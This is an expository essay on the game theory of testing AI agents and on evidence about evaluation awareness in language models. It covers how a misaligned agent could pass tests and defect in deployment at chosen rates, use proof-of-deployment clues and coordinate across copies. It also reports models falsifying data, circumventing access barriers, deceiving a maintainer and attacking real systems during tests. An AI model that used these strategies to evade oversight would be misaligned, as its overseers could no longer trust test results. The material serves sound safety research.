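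| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the agent does better by choosing left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2, while the agent gets 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the simulator always simulates. Because she sees the agent's move before choosing her own, the agent can commit to right. She responds with up, which gives the agent 2 and her only 1.

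Simulation can hurt both players if cooperation depends on a secret. For example, suppose two people can found a company that earns each of them 100. One puts her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The other doesn't try to guess it because he would almost certainly fail and go to jail. But if he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the company.

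In some games, the players cooperate only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive, because one player would opt out if the other always simulated, and the other would opt out if she could never simulate. Determining whether simulation would improve a game is computationally hard in general.

### Agents that randomise unpredictably

In the 2023 model, simulation reveals the AI's exact action, even if the AI chooses at random. A programmer could do this by running the simulation with the same random seed as the deployed copy. Someone using a language model through an ordinary chat window can't, because each run samples its output at random again.

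*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns the probabilities of the agent's actions but not which action it will take. For example, simulating a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability doesn't help the simulator win.

In one trust game, Bob sends a robot to do business with Alice. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn 20. If it defects, Bob gains 100 and Alice loses 100. Simulating the robot costs 2.

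Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it, because she would gain on average. He can lower the rate to 85%, where her average gain of 2 just covers the cost of simulation. He can go slightly lower still, because she has already spent the 2 by the time she decides, so she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. But if Bob sends a robot that barely meets this standard, Alice loses almost 2 on average by simulating it. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to send a cooperative robot, and she walks out.

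Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever the simulated player sees the other player's move before choosing its own, this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players.

Trust becomes possible again if Alice has a good option between full trust and walking out. Suppose she can keep her money somewhere safer but more heavily taxed. She and Bob then earn only 10 each if the robot cooperates, but it can take only 25 from her if it defects. The robot can't tell whether she trusts it fully or partially.

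Bob now has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate at about 88%. If it fell lower, Alice would switch from full to partial trust after simulating the robot, and Bob's average payoff would drop from 29 to 12. At 88%, Alice earns about 5.9 on average by trusting the robot fully.

If simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise partly trusts the robot without checking. Simulating saves her 25 when Bob has sent the defecting robot, an average of 2, which just offsets the 2 she gives up to simulate. She earns about 3.4 on average and he earns about 17, while both would get nothing if she walked out. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for other games with degrees of trust, provided the simulated player gains enough from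 full trust.

Simulation can also help players who first have to agree on a joint project but favour different ones. Bob mostly sends a robot set up for Alice's favourite project and sometimes one set up for his own, so Alice can simulate the robot to find out which project to join.

Unpredictability can even make cooperation easier by protecting secrets. In the password example, someone who learns only probabilities can't discover a randomly generated password, so the founders can safely start their company.

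If Alice runs a language model once, she sees a single draw, not its probabilities. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by sampling to future work, but we can analyse a simple version with the formula for the coding assistant. Suppose Alice runs the robot *N* times and trusts it only if it cooperates every time. If it cooperates with probability *q*, Bob's average payoff is

*q*ᴺ(100 − 80*q*).

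With one run, Bob does best at *q* = 5/8. If Alice trusted such a robot after seeing it cooperate once, she would lose 25 on average, so one cooperative run isn't a reason to trust it. With four or more runs, Bob does best to send a robot that always cooperates. But Alice has to commit to making all the runs, because if she were sure that the robot always cooperated, she would rather save the cost and make none.

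### Simulations within simulations

In the trust games, only one player simulates the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study agents that together watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

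A single simulation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a device runs copies of the two agents, shows the real agents what the copies did, and then lets the real agents choose. The copies have no simulation to watch, so an agent that sees one knows that it is real and that nobody will respond to its choice. It therefore defects.

In recursive joint simulation, the copies can also watch a simulation before they act, and so can the copies inside that simulation. To prevent an endless series of simulations, the device refuses each attempt to simulate with some small probability, such as 1%. The agents at that level then have to act without watching a simulation, and the agents at each higher level see the results from all the levels below before they act. An agent that has seen seven results knows that there are seven levels below it, but not how many are above. Only the real agents' choices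 affect the payoffs, and every copy cares only about those payoffs.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. Let *p* be the probability that the device runs a simulation when asked. However many results an agent has seen, it should believe that it is real with probability 1 − *p*. If it defects when it is real, it gets 5 instead of 3. If it defects in a simulation, all the agents above it will see this and defect, so the real payoff will be 2 instead of 3. Cooperating is at least as good if

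*p* × 1 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

When *p* = 99%, defecting gains the agent 0.02 on average and loses it 0.99.

Forgetting is essential here too, because an agent that knew it was past every simulation would defect. But when it chooses, the agent can see how many levels are below it, so it faces each information set at most once on any path and isn't absentminded. Thirding and double halving therefore agree, and so do CDT and EDT. Even under CDT, the agent has a reason to cooperate, because its choice may determine what the real agents see.

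The agents in the deepest simulation act first and the real agents act last, so the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which only the final round counts and no player knows which round is final. If we number the rounds from zero, round *k* is the last with probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*). This is also the weight of round *k* in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts *p* times as much as the one before. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

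The agents can therefore achieve anything the folk theorem allows in repeated games. Roughly, if *p* is high enough, any possible combination of average payoffs can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. These outcomes include mutual cooperation and extortion, in which one agent has to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of levels below is divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because people would probably have to agree to use it and would agree only if they expected to gain.

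A known limit on the number of simulations can destroy cooperation. If the device never runs more than three levels of simulation, an agent that sees three results knows that it is real and defects. An agent that sees two is either real or knows that the agents above it will defect anyway, so it defects too, and the same reasoning leads agents at every level to defect. In games other than the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is sometimes possible even with a fixed number of rounds.

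Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which the agents couldn't tell simulation from reality. Alice and Bob are each willing to donate up to $100,000 to a charity if the other also gives generously. Each sends a program to Cecile, a trusted third party. The program takes a list of simulated donations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the programs recursively and pays what the top-level ones return. Each program receives only a list of numbers, which doesn't show whether its output will move real money. But if the agents had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

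### When a better memory hurts both sides

Better memory never makes a single player's best plan worse, but with two players it can leave both worse off. In an example from *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Alice can try an investment bot called Bobble for free. If Bobble defects during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cooperates, it gets access to her money, which it can then invest for her or steal.

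A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over has a reason to cooperate both during the trial and afterward, so Alice trusts it and they both gain. If the bot had perfect recall, Alice would walk out because she would foresee it cooperating in the trial and then stealing the money.

For example, suppose investing honestly is worth 2 to the bot, stealing is worth 3, and failing the trial is worth 0. By the formula for an agent that faces one test, the forgetful bot always cooperates and earns 2, because stealing is worth less than twice as much as honesty. A bot that remembers the trial would earn 3 if Alice stayed, but she leaves, so it earns nothing. Forgetting in effect lets the bot commit to honesty, as long as Alice knows that it forgets. The paper proves that perfect recall can reduce both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they would be if the bot forgot.

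For single-player games, the paper defines the value of recall as the best payoff with perfect recall divided by the best payoff without it. The absent-minded driver can get 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 without, so the value of recall is 3. If a game has neither absentmindedness nor chance nodes, the value of recall is always 1.

If there is absentmindedness but no chance, the upper limit depends on how reliably a forgetful player can follow the best path. Suppose this path requires it to comply *N* times and then defect once, all in one information set. The player is most likely to follow the path if it complies with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), which succeeds with probability

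(*N*/(*N* + 1))ᴺ × 1/(*N* + 1).

The value of recall can't exceed 1 divided by this probability. For the driver, the probability is 1/4, so the limit is 4, above the true value of 3. For an agent that faces 1,000 tests and gains only by defecting in a single real task, the probability is about 1 in 2,720. No other path earns this agent anything, so perfect recall would multiply its best payoff by about 2,720.

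Chance can also make recall valuable, even without absentmindedness. Suppose a player sees one of *n* equally likely colours, names it, forgets it and then has to name it again. She always succeeds with perfect recall but succeeds with probability 1/*n* without it, so the value of recall is *n*. If a game has only one chance node and no absentmindedness, the value can't exceed the number of outcomes at that node. If a game has both chance and absentmindedness, multiplying the limits for each gives an overall limit. None of these limits applies to games with a second player like Alice.

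### Simulation alongside commitments, reputation and repetition

Simulation can do more for trust when the players have other ways to make themselves reliable. In the original trust game, Alice can't commit to simulating the AI. If she could, perhaps by paying the programmer in advance and showing Bobble the receipt, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate, and Alice would earn 18 instead of 16.25.

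To keep this commitment, Alice only has to resist the temptation to save 7. If she couldn't simulate Bobble, the AI would have to commit to honesty even though it could gain an extra 125 by stealing. Simulation therefore lets a much weaker commitment support cooperation. Even if Alice commits to simulating only just over five times out of six, Bobble still does best to cooperate, and she earns almost 19.2.

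Reputation can further reduce how often Alice simulates. Suppose Bobble would lose 100 in other business if it robbed her. Stealing would then be worth only 50 to it, so Alice could keep it honest by committing to simulate just over half the time. Without that commitment, Bobble's reputation wouldn't help her. The AI would still defect 7% of the time, because that rate depends on Alice's payoffs, but she would simulate less often, so it would rob her 3.5% of the time instead of 1.2%.

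Repeated business is similar. Suppose Alice plans to hire the AI every year for 20 years, but will leave for good if it robs her. The AI would gain 125 immediately by stealing but lose 25 for each remaining year, so it is tempted only if fewer than five years remain. Without simulation, Alice wouldn't hire it in the last year. The previous year would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every year. If she commits to simulating the AI in each of the last five years, it will cooperate for all 20. This costs her 35 in total, compared with 140 if she simulated it every year.

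If Bob's robot randomises unpredictably, Alice needs to do more than promise to simulate it. If that were her only promise, Bob would send a robot that cooperates just over 83% of the time. She would also have to promise to reject any robot that cooperates less than, say, 99% of the time. If he then sent one that cooperated 98% of the time, keeping her promise would mean giving up an average gain of 17.6.

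Bobble also has to be reliable. Kovařík and colleagues note that a company could share fake source code or change the code after sharing it. Making the AI unable to recognise a simulation doesn't protect Alice against this, because the AI that handles her money would have a different policy from the one she simulated.

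## Can language models tell tests from deployment in practice?

Most of the results so far about screening, restraining or trusting a forgetful agent assume that it can't tell tests or simulations from real use. Researchers have checked this assumption by asking models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, counting how often models remark unprompted that they may be in a test, and altering a model's internal representation of being tested to see whether its behaviour changes. By late 2026, strong models recognised many tests, but missed others and mistook some real work for a test. Recognising a test made some models behave better and others worse.

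### Asking models to sort transcripts

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, it asked a model up to five questions, such as whether an end user would use the output or an evaluator would score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The study's main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families beat its predecessors. OpenAI has since released several stronger models than GPT-5.4, the newest GPT model in the study.

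*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first large study of this kind, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It reported an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. The studies that reported 0.83 and 0.89 used different transcripts, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

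The models' judgments also depend on things unrelated to testing. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least like tests, and which model was in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the question also mattered. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive for the task, but did so about nine times in ten when asked where the transcript came from.

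Li and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit. A model that can't separate tests from real use even when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. Failure would therefore be good evidence that tests and real use belong to one information set, if the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked. Success is weaker evidence that they belong to separate sets, because the model may never raise the question while it works. The model being asked also judges a complete transcript, whereas an agent has to act partway through one.

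An average measure such as AUROC can also hide the most important clues. Suppose 1% of real requests contained proof of deployment and all other requests looked like tests. AUROC would be 0.505, hardly better than guessing, yet an agent could pass every test and defect whenever it saw the proof. If instead 90% of tests were obviously tests and the rest looked real, AUROC would be 0.95, but the overseer could compensate by running more tests. Proof of deployment is therefore the more dangerous kind of clue, and to find it researchers would have to look for real transcripts that a model never mistakes for tests.

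### Counting unprompted remarks

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators search it for signs that the model suspects a test. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a large comparison in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared six models' behaviour in a safety test called Respecting Warnings with similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for earlier tests, including some by Apollo Research. The last row comes from Li and colleagues' review of earlier work.

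| Model | Setting | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models | Respecting Warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models | Similar cases in real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "xhigh" effort | Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, "xhigh" effort | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
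| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the tests and the ways of counting differ. Comparisons within one set of tests mostly show newer models making more such remarks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

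*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that the model remarked more often than its recent predecessors that it was being tested. Results from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite, but Anthropic thought they were wrong.

In Hsu and Arnesen's study, neither a remark nor its absence showed for certain whether a model was in a test or in real use. The figures imply that a remark multiplies the odds of a test by about 2 to 18, depending on the model, and that silence reduces those odds to between a sixth and just over half of their original value. If remarks and silence were the only clues, each would appear in both tests and real use, and Chen and colleagues' result on full support suggests that an overseer could compensate by running more tests. But a model may respond to clues it never mentions.

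Remarks about being tested therefore give only a minimum for how often models suspect a test. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in fewer than 1% of runs, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware. Chains of thought can also become less informative as models improve. GPT-6 Astra often writes shorter ones than its predecessor and is better at controlling what it writes in them. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about how they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), the share that followed the rule rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence that Astra doesn't suspect one, though this doesn't mean that Astra conceals its suspicions.

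Even a large drop in misbehaviour can be weak evidence of better alignment if the model suspects it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task about AI welfare, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in only 17 of 10,000. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

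### Altering the internal representation

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads a prompt. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from these activations whether the prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could do this for all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Probes don't rely on the model's own answers, which may be dishonest. But a probe may detect a distinction that the model never uses. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found substantial gaps between detection and behaviour.

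Researchers can check whether a model uses the distinction between tests and deployment by steering it, which means pushing its activations away from the pattern associated with tests. If its behaviour changes while the prompt stays the same, the model's policy depends on something close to a belief that it is in a test. In game terms, successful steering would remove the clue that separates tests from deployment and merge the two information sets.

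Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, reports that the steered model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

An earlier experiment of the same kind on Opus 4.6 had a clearer control. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing one activation pattern that separated testing from ordinary conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced the model's remarks about tests. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

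In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI intervened in the written reasoning instead. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, such as withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the training also made the models' remarks about tests more explicit. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, which OpenAI acknowledged as a possible confounder.

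These experiments come closest to testing for separate information sets, but a null result doesn't rule them out, because the model might represent tests in a way the researchers didn't find. The researchers also add or remove the clue themselves, so a positive result doesn't show how often it occurs outside the laboratory.

### Better behaviour in tests, or worse

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) added a line to the start of a honeypot prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

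The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. If it holds up, Fable 5.2 follows different policies in situations it can tell apart, as a strategic agent would. The result also suggests that the model had not reliably recognised the honeypot, or had not acted on its suspicions, because otherwise the extra line would have changed little.

Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. Their test starts just after a model has run into a barrier, such as an error message denying it access, and the model passes if it doesn't look for a way around it. All six models respected such barriers more often in real use than in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

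The models' guesses about the test's purpose may help explain this. Models passed 46.1% of the time overall, compared with 61.3% when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. In the latter case, perhaps they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The models came up with these guesses themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the guesses caused the behaviour. The researchers also caution that they could match the tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

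A coding company that relied on such a test would overestimate the harm its assistant would do, but it might still choose the right assistant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A recognisable test can therefore help a company compare two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

In the testing games, a misaligned agent gains nothing from the test itself and complies only to reach deployment. The games therefore leave out agents like Hsu and Arnesen's models, which seem to have responded partly to what they thought the test rewarded. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The evidence so far gives no general rule for correcting test scores for it, because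 even the direction of the error varies.

### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

A model can also believe it is in a test when its actions have real effects. In a testing game this mistake is harmless, because a misaligned agent complies when it suspects a test. But a model that thinks nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Several times in 2026, models being tested for hacking ability acted against real systems. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed one case from its own routine testing. Agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had tried to tamper with an open-source software project and deceive its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). In another case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags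 gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that those models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity test and had tried to obtain information about it.

The models in these cases don't all seem to have made the same mistake. In the Hugging Face case, the models were right that they had a test to solve, and they went outside the test to solve it. UK AISI's findings in the Astra system card include some other incidents in which models from developers other than OpenAI wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then exceeded their instructions. Anthropic later wrote that the disclosures had increased its uncertainty.

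UK AISI then built a test based on such cases, using other language models to simulate every response from the outside world. GPT-6 Astra had to solve a difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it.

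Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. But the earlier incidents suggest that a model can also conclude this wrongly. UK AISI hadn't yet established how much the belief affected Astra's actions. Astra also often asked for permission, and in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

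For an agent that wants to finish its task but avoid real harm, uncertainty can have the opposite effect to the one in the testing games. Suppose the agent gains 1 by overstepping its instructions, whether in a test or in real use, but overstepping in real use also causes harm that it counts as a loss of *h*. It oversteps if *h* times the probability that the situation is real is less than 1. If half of all such situations are real, it holds back whenever *h* is above 2. If 99 in 100 are simulated, it holds back only if *h* is above 100. Adding realistic tests would therefore make the coding company's misaligned assistant more careful but could make this agent more reckless.

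### Building tests from real work

Developers increasingly build tests from records of real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools Astra used and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's files.

To check how realistic this was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and the new version and asked which was real. It wrongly chose the new version 42.6% of the time, so its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is roughly comparable with an AUROC and is well below the 0.76 to 0.89 in Li and colleagues' study, though the judge and the material were different.

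Other signs were less clear. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, while the rate in the original conversations was 0.76%. OpenAI put more weight on the 42.6% figure because several models had produced the original conversations. It also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in simulations and in real use.

A monitoring system flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of being in a simulation, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Astra's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from the awareness it expressed, although it may have recognised some simulations without saying so.

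This kind of testing needs a large sample. Severe misbehaviour was so rare that 1,000 tasks would have produced about 0.6 flags for Astra and 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, too few to tell the models apart. The company also needs permission to use the records and enough surviving data to recreate each task's environment. It replayed only the last turn, and its employees' requests may differ from its customers'.

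A replayed conversation also contains text written by the original model. Li and colleagues tried to remove that model's influence by having the model under test rewrite up to the last nine messages, but the original model's identity still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family where possible.

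A model may suspect it is being tested because of its surroundings or because of the task, and UK AISI tried to separate the two. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, it collected examples of real use from its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It then built a simulated coding environment that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 could still distinguish the test scenarios from deployment when asked, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test.

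OpenAI also paused internal deployment of a model that had caused failures, then turned those failures into new tests. According to OpenAI, improving a model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in real use. This is more direct evidence of a test's value than a measure of realism, but tests made from past failures can't cover dangers that nobody has seen yet.

Developers also have to keep making their imitations more realistic. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at noticing when tools respond inconsistently or obstacles seem too convenient. Anthropic has started some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure. According to Business Standard, it still thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

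A test is most realistic when it runs in a real environment, but there the agents can do harm. In UK AISI's August incident, agents under test acted against a real project. In its later test of Astra, the institute gave the model no access to real networks, so it could do no harm outside the test, but the model sometimes detected that the simulation was inaccurate.

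## Do language-model agents act as one forgetful player?

Many copies of a language model act as one absent-minded driver only if tests look like deployment. The copies must also start each episode without memories of earlier ones, receive no messages from each other, draw their actions independently and pursue one goal well. Current systems break each of these four conditions at least some of the time.

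### Memory that the overseer lets through

Several kinds of software now give agents a memory. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from a conversation, then adds, updates or deletes them in a store. A-Mem keeps short linked notes, LightMem compresses conversations before storing them, and MemoryOS moves material between short-, mid- and long-term storage. Each looks up the entries that seem relevant to a new message and puts them in the prompt. A simpler way to give an agent a memory is to keep the whole transcript in a long context.

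The model is stateless. Perrier and Bennett point out that an agent seems to persist only as far as somebody selects, summarises and appends its earlier text. A gap in this history, they note, can reverse an earlier decision. They add that each feature of the context may carry less weight as the context grows.

Notes and long contexts therefore improve recall within a task, but what a deployed agent knows about its earlier tests still depends on the overseer. If she passes on its notes, it can count the tests it has taken, so she would have to keep it uncertain by making the number of tests random and secret. If she wipes the notes after every test, it is as forgetful as an agent without notes.

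But wiping the notes can create a new clue. Suppose the coding assistant keeps notes on each customer, and 100 customers send 100 requests each. Its notes are empty only for a customer's first request. If every test also starts with empty notes, the assistant can tell from any notes that it is deployed, and 99% of real requests come with notes. A misaligned assistant that gains nothing by complying will pass all 1,000 tests and then write 9,900 flawed programs. To prevent this, the company has to supply notes in tests as often as they occur in real use. Copies of notes from real work would be safest, since invented ones might look different.

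Long jobs cause a similar problem. If tests stop after 50 actions and real jobs run to 500, reaching a 51st action proves that the job is real. An agent that can see its own transcript could comply for the first 50 actions and then stop complying. The company would need to run at least some tests to full length.

Training can also carry information from tests to deployment. Kovařík and colleagues note that models train on a large share of the internet, and that some have direct access to it. Even with no memory of taking a test, a model may therefore recognise it if it was published, or infer from other material what tests look like.

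If the assistant recognises every test, it can infer that any unfamiliar request is real. The company therefore needs to keep some tests out of the training data. Only those tests will restrain a misaligned assistant, just as only the convincing tests did when most looked artificial.

Training the assistant on the company's own test results also means that the company deploys a version it hasn't tested. The new version may have learned to write secure code in general, or only when a request resembles the tests. The company needs new tests to find out which.

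### Messages between copies

In the simple testing model, each copy sees only what the overseer puts in its context. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. When a message from one copy enters another's context, the second copy is no longer in the information set the overseer designed. Its action can depend on what the first copy did or saw, so the overseer can no longer treat the two results as independent.

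Rare clues are more useful when copies can message each other. Suppose one copy in a thousand comes across proof that it is in a test. An isolated copy can use that proof only if it finds it itself. But if 1,200 copies share what they find, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds the proof and can tell the others.

Copies that communicate can also agree to act differently from each other, which the absent-minded driver can't do at his two exits. Suppose 11,000 copies of the coding assistant answer one request each. The company checks 1,000 of the answers at random and uses the other 10,000 only if it finds no flaw. A misaligned assistant needs just one flaw to get through. If each copy decides independently at random whether to write a flawed program, the best policy succeeds 72% of the time, as in the earlier example of a single catastrophic flaw. If the copies can agree that exactly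 one of them, picked at random, will write a flawed program, the success rate rises to 91%. Coordination matters much less if each flaw that gets through is worth the same to the assistant, because it raises the average number that get through only from 3.7 to about 3.9.

OpenAI says that it intends to keep agents isolated in most of its training and evaluation, but that it lets some delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. The theory can handle planned communication by treating the group as the player. If every copy sees every message, the group shares one memory, and the overseer can count its joint run as a single episode. But this leaves her with far fewer tests, since 1,200 agents working as one group provide only one. If the communication is unplanned, she doesn't know how many independent tests she has run.

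### Random choices at a chosen rate

In the coding example with 1,000 tests, a misaligned assistant with nothing to gain by complying does best by defecting about once in 1,000 requests. This requires it to defect at a chosen rate, and most of the evidence suggests that models are bad at this.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise, and ran each request 100 times. When the stated probability was 49%, the models answered 0 almost every time. In all eight models, the share of 1s jumped from near 0% to near 100% as the stated probability passed 50%. A higher temperature setting gives unlikely text a better chance, but raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum had almost no effect.

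Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same weakness in newer Gemini models. They told each model to guard four servers by inspecting one, chosen with equal probability. If a model did this, an attacker who knew how often it inspected each server would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 runs, the models inspected at least one server so rarely that the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

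*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 problems, such as drawing a number from a named distribution or shuffling a list. It collected 100 answers to each problem and checked whether they could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%. Reasoning helped somewhat. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions and also found that they sampled poorly. All these experiments came before GPT-6 Astra.

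Later stages of training seem to be part of the cause. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, for a random digit. The version trained to reason put 69% of its probability on the digit 3, while the base version, which lacked this training, put no more than 14% on any digit. Yang and Zhang suspect reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer.

The weakness may not last, because training can also improve sampling. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) treats accurate sampling as a skill that developers can teach by fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can already turn a supplied random seed into samples from a target distribution. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some frontier models can take an action at a very low rate when told the rate, but do much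 worse when they have to work out the best rate themselves.

In the coding example, the misaligned assistant does worse if it randomises poorly. Its best rate is one defection in 1,000 requests, at which an average of 3.7 flawed programs reach customers. If it aims for that rate but defects once in 10,000 requests, the average falls to 0.9. If it defects once in 100, the average falls to 0.004.

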